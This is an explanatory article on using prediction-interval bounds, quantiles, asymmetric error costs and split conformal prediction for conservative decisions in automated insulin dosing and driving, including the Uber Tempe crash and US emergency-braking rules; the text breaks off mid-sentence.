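# Using Prediction Interval Bounds to Make Conservative Decisions in Medical Dosing and Autonomous Driving

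## Prediction intervals and what their coverage promises

A prediction interval is a range of values, calculated from past data, that should contain one future outcome with a stated probability, such as 90%. It can accompany or replace a point forecast, which is a single-number prediction. Hurricane forecasters already publish a similar range, a cone of plausible tracks around the most likely one. Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021), in *Second opinion needed*, point out that officials can prepare for a storm far better with the cone than with a single landfall point. A machine that acts on forecasts, such as an insulin pump or a car following another car, can also use an interval. It takes the end of the range at which its action would do the most harm and acts as though that value were the forecast.

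An automated insulin dosing system combines a glucose sensor, a pump and an algorithm that sets insulin delivery. People with type 1 diabetes use such systems to keep their blood glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL; a value below 70 counts as hypoglycemia. *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes* (Galeano, Catena Mobilia et al., 2026) describes systems that commonly adjust delivery every five minutes and mostly forecast glucose 30 to 60 minutes ahead. The forecasts are good but far from exact. For forecasts 30 minutes ahead, *Personalized Blood Glucose Forecasting from Limited CGM Data Using Incrementally Retrained LSTM* (Shen and Kleinberg, 2025) reports a root-mean-square error (a typical error that gives large misses more weight) of 10.23 mg/dL on one dataset and 13.41 on another. At one hour, *MetaboNet-Bench*, a benchmark for glucose forecasting, lists two models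 with errors of 15.4 and 15.9 mg/dL.

Suppose the forecast is as likely to be too high as too low, and the algorithm gives exactly enough insulin to bring the forecast down to 70 mg/dL. Glucose then ends up below 70 half the time. Aiming higher reduces this risk, but if errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 mg/dL, a forecast of 90 still leaves a 9% chance of hypoglycemia. Commercial systems do aim higher, with targets between 87 and 180 mg/dL according to Galeano and colleagues, but a fixed margin doesn't adjust for how uncertain a particular forecast is.

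Point forecasts cause the same problem in driving. Adaptive cruise control holds a chosen speed and slows the car when the vehicle ahead comes too close, so it has to forecast what that vehicle will do next. Lee, Han and Chung (2026), in *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control*, simulated a lead vehicle whose acceleration varied almost symmetrically around zero. The natural point forecast is zero acceleration, meaning that the lead vehicle holds its speed. But about half the time it is slowing down, and a gap that is only just safe under the forecast is then too short.

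### Bounds, quantiles and calibration

In both examples the immediate danger is an outcome below the forecast, either lower glucose or a lower (more negative) acceleration. A one-sided bound is enough here, meaning a single upper or lower limit that should hold with a stated probability.

Such bounds are quantiles. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard definition, in which the quantile at level p is the smallest value z for which the probability of an outcome at or below z is at least p. With a forecast of 90 mg/dL and the bell curve above, the 5% quantile is about 65 mg/dL, which is also the 95% lower bound. A pump that acts on 65 will hold back insulin that a pump acting on 90 might give. The 95% quantile is about 115, so a two-sided 90% interval runs from about 65 to 115.

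The misses of a 90% prediction interval may not divide evenly between the two sides, so its lower end is not necessarily a 95% lower bound. The interval could meet its 90% target with every miss on the dangerous side. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, note that a guarantee for each side separately is strictly stronger than the usual guarantee for both together.

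Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall within their intervals, and the miscoverage rate, written α, is the share allowed to fall outside. Angelopoulos and colleagues write the usual requirement as

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α,

where X is what the system knows about the new case (recent glucose readings, say), C(X) is the interval it issues and Y is the outcome. With α = 0.05, at least 95% of outcomes should fall inside.

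The stated coverage of a prediction interval can differ widely from its actual coverage. *Degrees of uncertainty*, a study of core body temperature in extreme environments, compared two prediction methods at a stated coverage of 90%. One method's intervals contained 94.75% of the measured values, and the other's contained 14.78%. Forecasters call stated probabilities calibrated when they match observed frequencies. If a calibrated model predicts a 10% chance of hypoglycemia on many occasions, hypoglycemia follows on about one in ten of them. Similarly, if it produces many 90% intervals, about 90% of them contain the outcome.

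### One outcome or an average

A prediction interval gives a range for one future outcome, whereas a confidence interval gives a range for a fixed but unknown quantity, such as an average or a rate. Their widths can differ by a factor of twenty or more.

Suppose a glucose model has forecast 95 mg/dL on 400 occasions, and the actual outcomes had a bell-shaped distribution with a mean of 95 and a standard deviation of 15. A 95% confidence interval for the average outcome runs from 93.5 to 96.5 mg/dL, while a 95% prediction interval for the next outcome runs from about 66 to 124. With 40,000 occasions, the confidence interval would shrink to a tenth of its width, but the prediction interval would hardly change. A pump that used the confidence interval instead of the prediction interval would treat 93.5 as its worst case, and glucose would fall below that value on 46% of occasions.

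*Prediction Interval*, an article on the replication of scientific studies, describes researchers who mistake a 95% confidence interval for the range that will capture 95% of future results. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, finds that misreadings of confidence intervals are common in every population studied, including people with long experience. Training may be part of the reason. *Introducing prediction intervals for sample means* (Contini, Spence and Stanley, 2024) observes that prediction may get little attention outside regression. The distinction also matters for devices, because a manufacturer may establish with 95% confidence that a sensor's average error is below some limit without placing any limit on the error of the next reading.

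### Coverage on average and coverage in each kind of case

The requirement above concerns marginal coverage, which is coverage averaged over all cases. Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* that coverage can be right on average without being right for each individual. Conditional coverage is stronger because it requires the interval to contain the stated share of outcomes for each kind of case separately. Kompa and colleagues compare marginal coverage to the average five-year survival rate for a cancer, and conditional coverage to the rate predicted for one patient from that patient's clinical features.

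Average coverage can hide much lower coverage in some conditions. Suppose a glucose model's intervals contain 98% of outcomes on ordinary days but only 70% in the hours after hard exercise. If those hours account for 10.7% of forecasts, overall coverage is 0.893 × 98% + 0.107 × 70%, or 95%.

| Kind of case | Share of forecasts | Coverage | Misses per 1,000 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common (ordinary days) | 89.3% | 98% | 18 |
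| Rare (after hard exercise) | 10.7% | 70% | 32 |
| All | 100% | 95% | 50 |

The model's intervals meet their 95% coverage target exactly, but nearly two thirds of the misses fall in one ninth of the cases. A patient who exercises every day would be much less protected than the 95% figure suggests. A car has the same problem if its intervals fit motorway traffic well but fit the approach to a junction badly.

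One common cause is that the simplest methods put the same margin around every forecast, which is too wide where outcomes vary little and too narrow where they vary a lot. Adjusting the margin to each case reduces the problem, but no method can guarantee conditional coverage in general without further assumptions.

### The price of width

Coverage alone is easy to achieve. An interval from minus infinity to plus infinity contains every outcome, but no pump or car could act on it. Finite intervals also become less useful as their coverage rises. With a forecast of 90 mg/dL and the same bell curve, the lower bound is 65 at the 95% level, 55 at 99% and 44 at 99.9%, and there is no finite bound at 100%. A pump that always acted on the 99.9% bound would withhold insulin from a patient who almost certainly needed some.

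For this reason forecasters judge intervals on width as well as coverage. *Forecast Evaluation of Quantiles, Prediction Intervals, and other Set-Valued Functionals* (2019) adopts Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery's 2007 principle that a forecast should be as sharp, or concentrated, as possible, subject to being calibrated. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) explains that calibration comes first because a narrow forecast is not trustworthy without it, although a calibrated forecast may still be too wide to be informative.

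In *Predicting Emergency Department Patient Arrivals at Hospitals Using Machine Learning Techniques*, intervals with a stated level of 90% covered 91.4% of outcomes at an average width of 15.5 patients. Raising the stated level to 95% increased coverage to 94.0% and average width to 17.8 patients. *Safe Adaptive Cruise Control Under Perception Uncertainty* (2024) derives the same relation between coverage and width within a car's controller, where a lower miscoverage rate widens the band of predicted gaps to the lead vehicle and so tightens the limit on following distance. Lee and colleagues measured what a car gains by accepting a small miscoverage rate. A worst-case design had to allow for braking at 8 m/s², the hardest in the simulation, while their statistical bound allowed for 2.10 m/s² on average. The difference of 5.90 m/s² was added directly to the acceleration the controller could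 permit.

Average width can also be a misleading measure of a prediction interval's quality. *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction* (Min, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two doctors who estimate recovery times when 60% of patients recover within four years and 80% within five. Alice gives every patient an interval from zero to four years. Bob gives a random three quarters of his patients an interval from zero to five years and tells the rest that they will recover immediately. Both reach 60% coverage (for Bob, 0.75 × 80%), but Bob's average width is 3.75 years and Alice's is 4. Judged by coverage and average width, the two usual measures, Bob is the better forecaster, even though a quarter of his patients get a worthless answer and a patient who asked twice might get two different answers.

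### Noise and lack of data

A prediction interval can be wide for two reasons. Dünger, Mäusel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainties in outcome modelling in radiation oncology*, distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise and randomness in the data, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, for instance where observations are sparse. More patients or a simpler model can reduce epistemic uncertainty. The same meal and the same dose may lead to different glucose values on two evenings, and more records will not remove that variation. For a patient who started on the pump yesterday, there is also epistemic uncertainty, which a few weeks of readings will reduce.

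The textbook prediction interval for a straight-line fit, with which Kompa and colleagues begin their survey of methods, contains both parts:

ŷ ± t · s · √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / ((n − 1)sₓ²))

Here ŷ is the point forecast, s the standard deviation of the model's errors, t a multiplier close to 2 for 95% coverage, and n the number of past cases. The input for the new case is x, and the past inputs have mean x̄ and standard deviation sₓ. The 1 under the root represents the noise in a single outcome and does not shrink as n grows. The other two terms represent uncertainty about the fitted line. Both shrink as n grows, and the last one is larger the further x is from x̄. Without the 1, the formula gives a confidence interval for the average outcome, which, unlike the prediction interval, narrows toward zero width as n grows.

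In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) dispute this division. They argue that two terms are too few for what researchers want to express, and that the literature has used each for several distinct quantities. They would start from the decision and its loss, a number for how bad an action is given the outcome, and measure uncertainty as the loss a decision-maker expects from the best available action. With squared error as the loss, this measure is the variance; other losses give other measures. Their criticism of the definitions is persuasive, but the rough division is still useful for a pump or a car because it helps identify which bounds more data will tighten and which will stay wide.

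### Exchangeability and the origin of the method

Past errors help predict the next error only if the next case resembles the past ones. The usual formal version of this condition is exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the cases, including the new one, is equally likely. Independent draws from one unchanging source are exchangeable, and so are random draws without replacement from a fixed pool. If 19 past errors and the new one are exchangeable, the new one has a 1 in 20 chance of being the largest (ignoring ties), so the largest past error is a 95% upper bound on it.

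Neither the pump nor the car fully meets this condition. The order of glucose readings taken five minutes apart matters, and patients change over time. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) gives a simple example: if outcomes grow more variable, new errors tend to exceed old ones and coverage can fall below the stated level, and if outcomes grow less variable, coverage can rise above it. Lee and colleagues avoided the difficulty by drawing the lead vehicle's acceleration independently every hundredth of a second, but a real driver who brakes usually keeps braking for some time. They acknowledge that their guarantee does not directly extend to accelerations that depend on earlier ones, or to a change in how lead vehicles behave.

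Even when the condition holds, the stated coverage is also an average over possible calibration sets, the held-out past cases used to set the interval's width. The true coverage of a 95% method varies from one calibration set to another. For independent cases, a result that Angelopoulos and colleagues prove implies that this variation has a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points for sets of 99 cases and 0.7 points for sets of 999.

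Small variations of this kind can determine whether a system meets its target. Lee and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated trials, each with its own calibration set, and wanted at least 85% of them to keep a safe gap through at least 80% of ten-step windows. Ten steps last a tenth of a second, so this target is only a demonstration and falls far short of what real roads would require. A bound with ordinary marginal coverage, which allowed for braking of 1.56 m/s² on average, succeeded in 52% of trials. The bound of 2.10 m/s², which includes a margin against an unlucky calibration set, succeeded in 99.97%. They call the second bound "conditional", meaning conditional on the calibration set, not on the kind of case.

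In 1941 the statistician Samuel Wilks introduced tolerance limits, which guarantee, with a specified level of confidence, that at least a specified share of outcomes will fall within them. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their colleagues developed conformal prediction from the late 1990s and set it out in a 2005 book. It builds on related ideas to put intervals around any model's forecasts without assuming the shape of the model's error distribution.

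## Weighing the cost of each kind of error

Giving one unit of insulin too many does a different harm from giving one too few, just as braking for nothing causes different trouble from failing to brake. Whether a system should act on an upper or a lower bound, and at what level, depends on how these harms compare. The standard way to compare them comes from the problem of deciding how many newspapers a seller should order before knowing how many people will want one.

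### From two costs to one quantile

*Survey of Data-driven Newsvendor* (2024) describes the seller's problem with two costs. Each newspaper ordered beyond demand costs c_o (o for overage), and each newspaper short of demand costs c_u (u for underage). For insulin, let a be the dose and Y the number of units the patient turns out to need. The loss is then

c_o · (a − Y) if the dose is too large, and c_u · (Y − a) if it is too small.

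Consider a slight increase in the dose. If the dose already covers the need, which happens with probability P(Y ≤ a), the increase adds to the excess and costs c_o per unit. Otherwise it reduces the shortfall and saves c_u per unit. A larger dose is worthwhile until the expected cost of the increase equals the expected saving:

c_o · P(Y ≤ a) = c_u · (1 − P(Y ≤ a)), so that P(Y ≤ a) = c_u / (c_u + c_o).

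The best dose is therefore the quantile of the patient's need at level c_u/(c_u + c_o). *Quantum Monte Carlo methods for Newsvendor problem with Multiple Unreliable Suppliers* (2024) derives the same quantile level for an order quantity by setting the derivative of the expected cost to zero. The expected cost is convex in the quantity ordered, so this point is a minimum.

If a newspaper costs the seller 25 cents and sells for a dollar, the seller loses 25 cents on each unsold copy and 75 cents on each missed sale. The seller should order the 75% quantile of demand, which is more than a typical day's demand. With insulin, too much is worse than too little, so the dose should be below the typical need. If a unit too many is nine times as harmful as a unit too few, the dose should be the 10% quantile of the patient's need, since 1/(1 + 9) is 10%. Suppose the need follows a bell curve with a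 mean of 5 units and a standard deviation of 1.5. The 10% quantile is then 5 − 1.28 × 1.5, or about 3.1 units, and this dose will exceed the need on one occasion in ten. Counting each missing unit as a harm of 1 and each excess unit as 9, the expected harm is 2.6, compared with 6.0 for the point forecast of 5 units.

The formula can also be used to find how much more harmful one error is assumed to be than the other, given the bound. Using a 95% bound in a pump implies that one error is 19 times as harmful as the other, and a 99% bound implies that it is 99 times as harmful. A designer who picks 95% out of habit is still assuming the 19-to-1 ratio, even without stating it.

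The same costs can train the forecasting model. For a quantile at level q, the pinball loss is

q · (y − a) if the outcome y is above the prediction a, and (1 − q) · (a − y) if it is below.

This is the newsvendor's loss divided by c_u + c_o. With q = 0.1, a prediction one unit too high has a loss of 0.9 and a prediction one unit too low has a loss of 0.1, so training lowers the predictions until about 10% of outcomes lie below them. *Neural Multi-Quantile Forecasting for Optimal Inventory Management* (2021) makes this connection for stock control, using the newsvendor formula to choose the quantile and then training a model to forecast it. A model trained on squared error learns the mean instead, and more data would only improve its estimate of the mean. *A bilevel framework for decision-making under uncertainty with contextual information* (2020) calls it "fundamentally inconsistent" to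 forecast the mean and then order that amount, because the best order is a quantile that generally differs from the mean.

The result assumes that loss grows in proportion to the size of the error. That is reasonable for stocking newspapers but doubtful for dosing insulin, and catastrophic losses call for other rules. The result is still a useful first approximation because it needs only one number, the ratio of the loss per unit of error in one direction to the loss per unit in the other.

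### How low and high glucose compare

The main evidence on both kinds of error comes from the Diabetes Control and Complications Trial of the early 1990s. The trial showed that intensive insulin treatment reduces the long-term complications of type 1 diabetes but can increase the risk of severe hypoglycemia (Kovatchev, 2012, *Diabetes Technology*). Severe hypoglycemia can cause stupor, unconsciousness and death within hours of a single excessive dose, while moderately high glucose does most of its damage over years.

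Low glucose is also dangerous because severe episodes are hard to foresee. In the trial, the known variables predicted only about 8% of them, and a later model raised this to 18%. Each episode can also make the next more dangerous. A healthy body responds to falling glucose by cutting its own insulin and releasing hormones that raise glucose. Diabetes impairs these defenses, and Kovatchev describes a "vicious cycle" in which repeated hypoglycemia weakens them further.

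Forecast and sensor errors have the same asymmetry. Torimoto and Okada (2026) warn in *Trends in accuracy management of continuous glucose monitoring systems* that an error of only 15 to 20 mg/dL can matter in a system that doses automatically. A falsely low reading may lead the patient to eat carbohydrate they don't need, while a falsely high one may lead the patient or pump to give too much insulin and cause hypoglycemia.

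Kovatchev and his colleagues put numbers on the comparison with a risk function, which assigns a score to each glucose value (BG, in mg/dL):

f(BG) = 1.509 · ((ln BG)^1.084 − 5.381)

r(BG) = 10 · f(BG)²

The first formula stretches the low end of the glucose scale and compresses the high end. The second turns distance from the safest point, 112.5 mg/dL, into a risk between 0 and 100. The risk is just under 8 at both 70 and 180 mg/dL, and about 22 at both 50 and 250. A fall of 62.5 mg/dL from the safest point is therefore about as risky as a rise of 137.5.

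Under this function, the penalty ratio between low and high glucose grows with distance from the safest point. The two sides are nearly equal close to that point, but glucose 50 mg/dL below it carries 2.5 times the risk of glucose 50 mg/dL above it, and at a distance of 80 mg/dL the ratio is 5.2. The function therefore leads to less caution than the newsvendor example. If glucose forecasts have a standard deviation of 15 mg/dL and r is the loss, the expected risk is lowest when the pump steers the forecast to about 115 mg/dL, only 3 above the safest point. With a constant penalty ratio of 9 to 1 around the same point, the pump would steer the forecast to about 132 mg/dL.

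The function has some support from outcomes as a measure of low-glucose risk, but weaker support as a way to weigh low glucose against high. According to Kovatchev, the average of its low side over a patient's readings typically accounted for 40% to 55% of the variance in significant hypoglycemia over the following three to six months. The relative weight it gives to low and high glucose comes from a rescaling that makes the two ends of the range symmetric, not from a count of injuries on each side.

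Clinicians' judgments give another estimate. Klonoff, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Glycemia Risk Index (GRI) of Hypoglycemia and Hyperglycemia*, asked 330 experienced clinicians to rank 14-day glucose records from 225 adults who used insulin. They then fitted a formula that predicts the rankings from the percentage of time each patient spent in four ranges:

| Glucose range (mg/dL) | Weight per percentage point of time | Weight relative to 180–250 |
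|---|---|---|
| Below 54 | 3.0 | 3.75 |
| 54 to 70 | 2.4 | 3 |
| 180 to 250 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Above 250 | 1.6 | 2 |

The formula's scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the rankings, so an hour of mildly low glucose counted about as much as three hours of mildly high glucose. If that ratio carried over to units of insulin, it would put the dose at the 25% quantile of need, well above the 10% quantile in the earlier example. It may not, because the weights apply to time spent in a range, and an extra unit may change glucose by a different amount, or for a different length of time, than a missing one. Klonoff and colleagues also stress that the index predicts clinicians' judgments rather than patients' outcomes, and that other clinicians might have ranked the records differently.

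### Error grids

An error grid applies this kind of judgment to individual glucose readings. It plots each measured value against a reference value and divides the chart into zones by clinical risk, so two errors of equal size can fall into different zones. The Clarke grid of 1987 was the first in wide use, followed by the Parkes grid of 1994 and the Surveillance Error Grid of 2014. *The Diabetes Technology Society Error Grid and Trend Accuracy Matrix* (2024) presents the newest version, for which 89 experts smoothed the borders of the 2014 grid and defined five zones, from A (no risk) to E (extreme risk), for both fingerstick meters and continuous monitors.

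The 2024 version also scores the direction and speed of change, and it ranks errors that could lead to too much insulin one category worse than opposite errors of the same size. Healio's *New error grid better tailored to assess CGM accuracy* (2025) reports that a monitor creates a mild risk if it slightly understates the change in glucose and a moderate risk if it slightly overstates it. The risk is high if the monitor substantially understates a rise and extreme if it substantially overstates one.

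Tan and McBeth (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification in neural network-based glucose prediction for diabetes*, used the new grid to test several models on data from 25 people with type 1 diabetes. For forecasts 30 minutes ahead, their best model placed 96.8% of predictions in zone A. The rank correlation between the model's estimated uncertainty and the size of its error was 0.68, but the correlation between uncertainty and the risk zone was only 0.21. Part of this gap is unavoidable because nearly all the predictions fall in one zone. Even so, a wide interval indicates that a forecast may be far off, and the designer still has to work out separately how much harm the error would do.

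### When too little insulin is the greater danger

Too little insulin can sometimes be more dangerous than too much. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin of their own, and without any they can develop ketoacidosis, in which the body burns fat for fuel and the by-products turn the blood acidic. Ketoacidosis can kill, and it can begin within hours if an insulin pump stops delivering. Tan and McBeth list it as a short-term complication of high glucose, alongside the convulsions and coma that low glucose can cause.

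The first missing unit of insulin usually does little harm, because the patient's glucose runs somewhat high for an afternoon and a later dose corrects it. A missing unit does far more harm if the pump has already held back insulin for hours and glucose is at 300 mg/dL and climbing. Suppose a unit too few is then four times as harmful as a unit too many. The formula gives the 80% quantile, and if the patient's need has the same bell curve as before, the best dose is 6.3 units, about twice the 3.1 units of the first example. Both doses are conservative because each guards against the more harmful error.

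Underdosing can also do harm that builds up over time. A dose of 3.1 units is 38% below the average need of 5, which may be acceptable at one meal to reduce the risk of an overdose. But if the pump underdosed this much at every meal and nothing corrected it later, the patient's average glucose would rise and bring on the long-term complications that intensive treatment is meant to prevent. The harm assigned to each missing unit therefore has to include the effect of repeated shortfalls.

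### Missed braking and needless braking

Emergency braking is closer to a yes-or-no choice, but the same fraction applies. Let p be the probability of a collision if the car doesn't brake. Braking is the better choice when p times the cost of missed braking exceeds (1 − p) times the cost of needless braking. The car should therefore brake when

p > (cost of needless braking) / (cost of needless braking + cost of missed braking).

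If failing to brake when needed does 999 times as much harm as a needless stop, the car should brake at any collision probability above 0.1%. But harmless moments vastly outnumber dangerous ones, and when the probability is just above that threshold, about 999 of every 1,000 hard stops are needless. These stops, which drivers call phantom braking, may cause rear-end collisions, and drivers who have been through several may switch the system off. The ratio of harms also changes from moment to moment, because a needless stop does little harm on an empty street and a great deal with a truck close behind at motorway speed.

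A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows what can happen when a design gives heavy weight to avoiding false alarms. On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental automated driving system was traveling at 39 mph when it struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the system first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. It did not determine that a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds before impact. By then the car could no longer avoid her, and Uber's design ruled out emergency braking that would only reduce the force of a crash.

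IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* describes a feature called "action suppression", which delayed any planned braking for one second while it alerted the human operator. Uber's engineers had added it so that false alarms would not cause extreme maneuvers. In an early statement quoted by KQED, the investigators said Uber's reason for disabling emergency braking under computer control was "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior".

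A rough calculation suggests how much difference the delay made. At 39 mph, a car covers about 21 meters in 1.2 seconds. Braking at 6 m/s² over that distance would have slowed it to about 16 mph at the end of it, ignoring the time brakes take to respond. If braking had started one second later, the car would still have been traveling at about 36 mph at that point.

Uber's design relied on a human operator to catch what the software missed, so it was less reckless on paper than it looks in hindsight. If an operator catches 95% of missed brakings, the expected harm from each one falls to a twentieth, and suppressing false alarms looks much more attractive. But the operator in Tempe was watching a television show on her phone. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash, with Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors. It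 also found that Uber had removed the second operator from its test cars and rarely checked how the remaining one behaved, which weakened the safeguard that the lower expected harm depended on.

US regulators now have to weigh the same two errors for ordinary cars. Congress ordered a standard for automatic emergency braking in 2021, and NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, issued it in May 2024 as Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 (*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). Most of its tests check for missed braking. The car must avoid hitting a stopped, slower or decelerating vehicle ahead, and pedestrians who cross the road, stand in it or walk along it. Some of these tests take place in darkness. Two false-activation tests check for needless braking. In one, the car drives over a steel trench cover, which can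 look like an obstacle to radar. In the other, it drives between stationary vehicles.

These two tests can catch a crude design flaw, but they reveal little about how often a car will brake for nothing in daily use. A system that brakes needlessly once in 10,000 miles could easily pass both, yet a million such cars, each driven 10,000 miles in a year, would make a million needless stops.

The standard is not yet in force. On November 24, 2026, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announced a proposal to move the deadline for large carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031. Preliminary tests of 2025 models had shown that current systems struggle to consistently avoid contact at high speed and in low light. The agency also asked for data on false-positive braking and the safety risks of unexpected braking, which suggests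 that it considers the harm from needless braking an open question. A court challenge to the standard has been on hold since February 2025, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, an analysis by the law firm Nelson Mullins.

The proposal to delay automatic emergency braking in new cars can be seen as cautious or as the opposite. NHTSA's administrator said the extra time would ensure that the systems are "thoroughly tested, reliable, and trusted". Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group quoted in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026), called the delay unnecessary and a danger to everyone on the road. The administrator gave weight to the errors of systems that brake badly, while the group gave weight to the crashes that better systems would prevent in the meantime. Whether for a regulator, a pump or a car, someone must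 state the cost of each error before it is clear which choice is conservative.

### Who sets the ratio, and how much it matters

In practice, expert panels and engineers set these ratios, often without writing them down as ratios. The glucose grids and indices are based on clinicians' opinions, and patients may reasonably disagree with them. An overdose is more dangerous for someone who lives alone and no longer feels the warning signs of hypoglycemia than for someone whose partner would notice. A pump could let each patient and doctor choose a ratio within limits. This kind of choice is harder to defend on the road, because the people who choose don't bear all the harm. Avoiding needless stops makes the ride better for passengers, but a missed stop may kill a pedestrian who had no say in the design.

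Nobody knows the ratio exactly, so the table shows how the dose in the insulin example changes across four ratios. The last column gives the increase in expected cost if the pump uses the ratio in that row but the true ratio is 9 to 1.

| Cost of a unit too many : a unit too few | Quantile | Dose (standard deviation 1.5) | Dose (standard deviation 0.5) | Extra expected cost if the truth is 9:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
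| 1:1 | 50% | 5.0 units | 5.0 units | 127% |
| 3:1 | 25% | 4.0 units | 4.7 units | 23% |
| 9:1 | 10% | 3.1 units | 4.4 units | none |
| 30:1 | 3.2% | 2.2 units | 4.1 units | 13% |

Raising the ratio tenfold, from 3:1 to 30:1, lowers the dose from 4.0 units to 2.2. That is a large difference for the patient, but the expected cost is less sensitive to errors in the ratio. A ratio about three times too low raises the expected cost by 23%, and one about three times too high raises it by 13%. Ignoring the asymmetry more than doubles it. A rough ratio is therefore much better than none, and in this example it is better to overstate the danger of an overdose than to understate it by the same factor.

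The choice of ratio matters less when forecasts are more precise. With a standard deviation of 0.5 units, the doses for 3:1 and 30:1 differ by 0.6 units instead of 1.8, so two doctors who disagree about the ratio would prescribe nearly the same dose.

Extreme ratios also rely on the far tail of the distribution, where data are scarce and a bell curve is least trustworthy. A ratio of r to 1 calls for the quantile at level 1/(r + 1). A bound that assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution therefore needs at least r exchangeable past cases, by the same counting that made the largest of 19 past errors a 95% bound. Nine cases are enough for a ratio of 9 to 1, but a designer who counts a death as 10,000 times worse than a needless stop needs at least 10,000.

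## Building the bounds and testing their coverage

The ratio of harms sets the level of a bound, such as 95%, but a model's own 95% bounds often hold in fewer than 95% of cases. Split conformal prediction can correct this for any model. The designer sets aside some cases with known outcomes, measures the model's error on each, and uses one of the larger errors as a safety margin.

### Split conformal prediction step by step

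The procedure has four steps:

1. Fit the forecasting model on one part of the data.
2. Take n other cases, the calibration set, and calculate the model's error on each.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
4. For a new case, add this error to the point forecast, subtract it, or do both.

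For a two-sided interval, the error is the absolute difference between forecast and outcome. For a lower bound on glucose, it is the forecast minus the actual value, which is large when glucose ends far below the forecast. With 199 calibration cases and α = 0.05, k is 200 × 0.95 = 190. If the 190th smallest error is 25 mg/dL, the lower bound is the forecast minus 25, so a forecast of 90 gives a bound of 65. A car can calculate a lower bound on the lead vehicle's acceleration in the same way.

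The proof is short. The designer fitted the model without the calibration cases or the new case, so if these n + 1 cases are exchangeable, their errors are too. Assume that no two errors are equal. The new error is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to n + 1. It is no larger than the k-th smallest calibration error exactly when it is among the k smallest of all n + 1 errors, which has probability

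k / (n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

In the example this is 190/200, or exactly 95%. In general, rounding up adds less than 1/(n + 1) to the coverage, and ties can only raise it. The argument doesn't depend on the shape of the error distribution or the quality of the model, although a poor model will have a wide margin.

The extra 1 in n + 1 counts the new case. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) notes that it makes the guarantee hold for finite samples. Its effect can be large when the sample is small. With 20 calibration cases, the formula picks the largest error and coverage is 20/21, or 95.2%. Using n instead would pick the second-largest error, and coverage would fall to 19/21, or 90.5%.

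Collecting 199 exchangeable cases is harder than collecting 199 readings. At one reading every five minutes, 199 readings from one patient span less than 17 hours, and errors close together in time are similar, so the readings contain far less information than 199 separate cases. Taking one reading from each of 199 patients avoids this problem, but the guarantee then applies to a random reading from a random new patient, and some patients may have much lower coverage than others.

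### Letting the width vary

The basic procedure subtracts the same 25 mg/dL on a quiet evening and after hard exercise. Conformalized quantile regression instead trains a model with the pinball loss to predict a low quantile, then corrects that prediction. For a lower bound, the error in step 2 becomes the predicted quantile minus the actual value, and step 4 subtracts the k-th smallest error from the predicted quantile. Suppose the model predicts a 5% quantile of 80 mg/dL for the quiet evening and 55 after exercise, and the k-th smallest error is 4. The bounds are then 76 and 51. If the predicted quantiles were too low to begin with, the k-th smallest error is negative and both bounds move up.

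Shen, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal prediction quantifies wearable cuffless blood pressure with certainty*, tested the two-sided version on 483 people who wore a sensor for 24 hours. They trained a model to predict the 5% and 95% quantiles of blood pressure. For each calibration case, they calculated

max(lower quantile − actual, actual − upper quantile),

which is positive when the actual value lies outside the predicted range and negative when it lies inside. They then moved both ends of every range outward by the k-th smallest of these values.

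| Measurement | Widening at each end for 90% (mmHg) | Measured coverage | Widening at each end for 95% (mmHg) | Measured coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systolic, day | 1.41 | 89.09% | 8.39 | 94.67% |
| Systolic, night | 4.34 | 91.72% | 10.19 | 96.60% |
| Diastolic, day | 1.15 | 90.60% | 5.85 | 95.55% |
| Diastolic, night | 3.32 | 91.65% | 7.31 | 95.49% |

All eight results are within two percentage points of their targets. For daytime systolic pressure, each extra point of coverage widened the interval by about 1.25 mmHg at each end.

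The intervals were still too wide to be very useful, because conformal prediction corrects the coverage of a model's intervals but doesn't make its forecasts more accurate. The model's average absolute error for systolic pressure was 14.27 mmHg, and the standard that Shen and colleagues used requires less than 5 mmHg for its top grade. With errors that large, a 90% interval has to span nearly 60 mmHg, which for many people includes both normal and high blood pressure.

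The guarantee is also still marginal, because one correction applies to every case. If the model's quantile is 2 mg/dL too high on ordinary days and 20 mg/dL too high after exercise, a correction of 4 mg/dL is too small after exercise.

### Bounding the average harm

A glucose value 1 mg/dL below the bound counts as a miss, and so does a value 40 below it. Conformal risk control replaces the count of misses with a loss that can depend on their size. The designer chooses a target for the average loss and takes the smallest margin m for which

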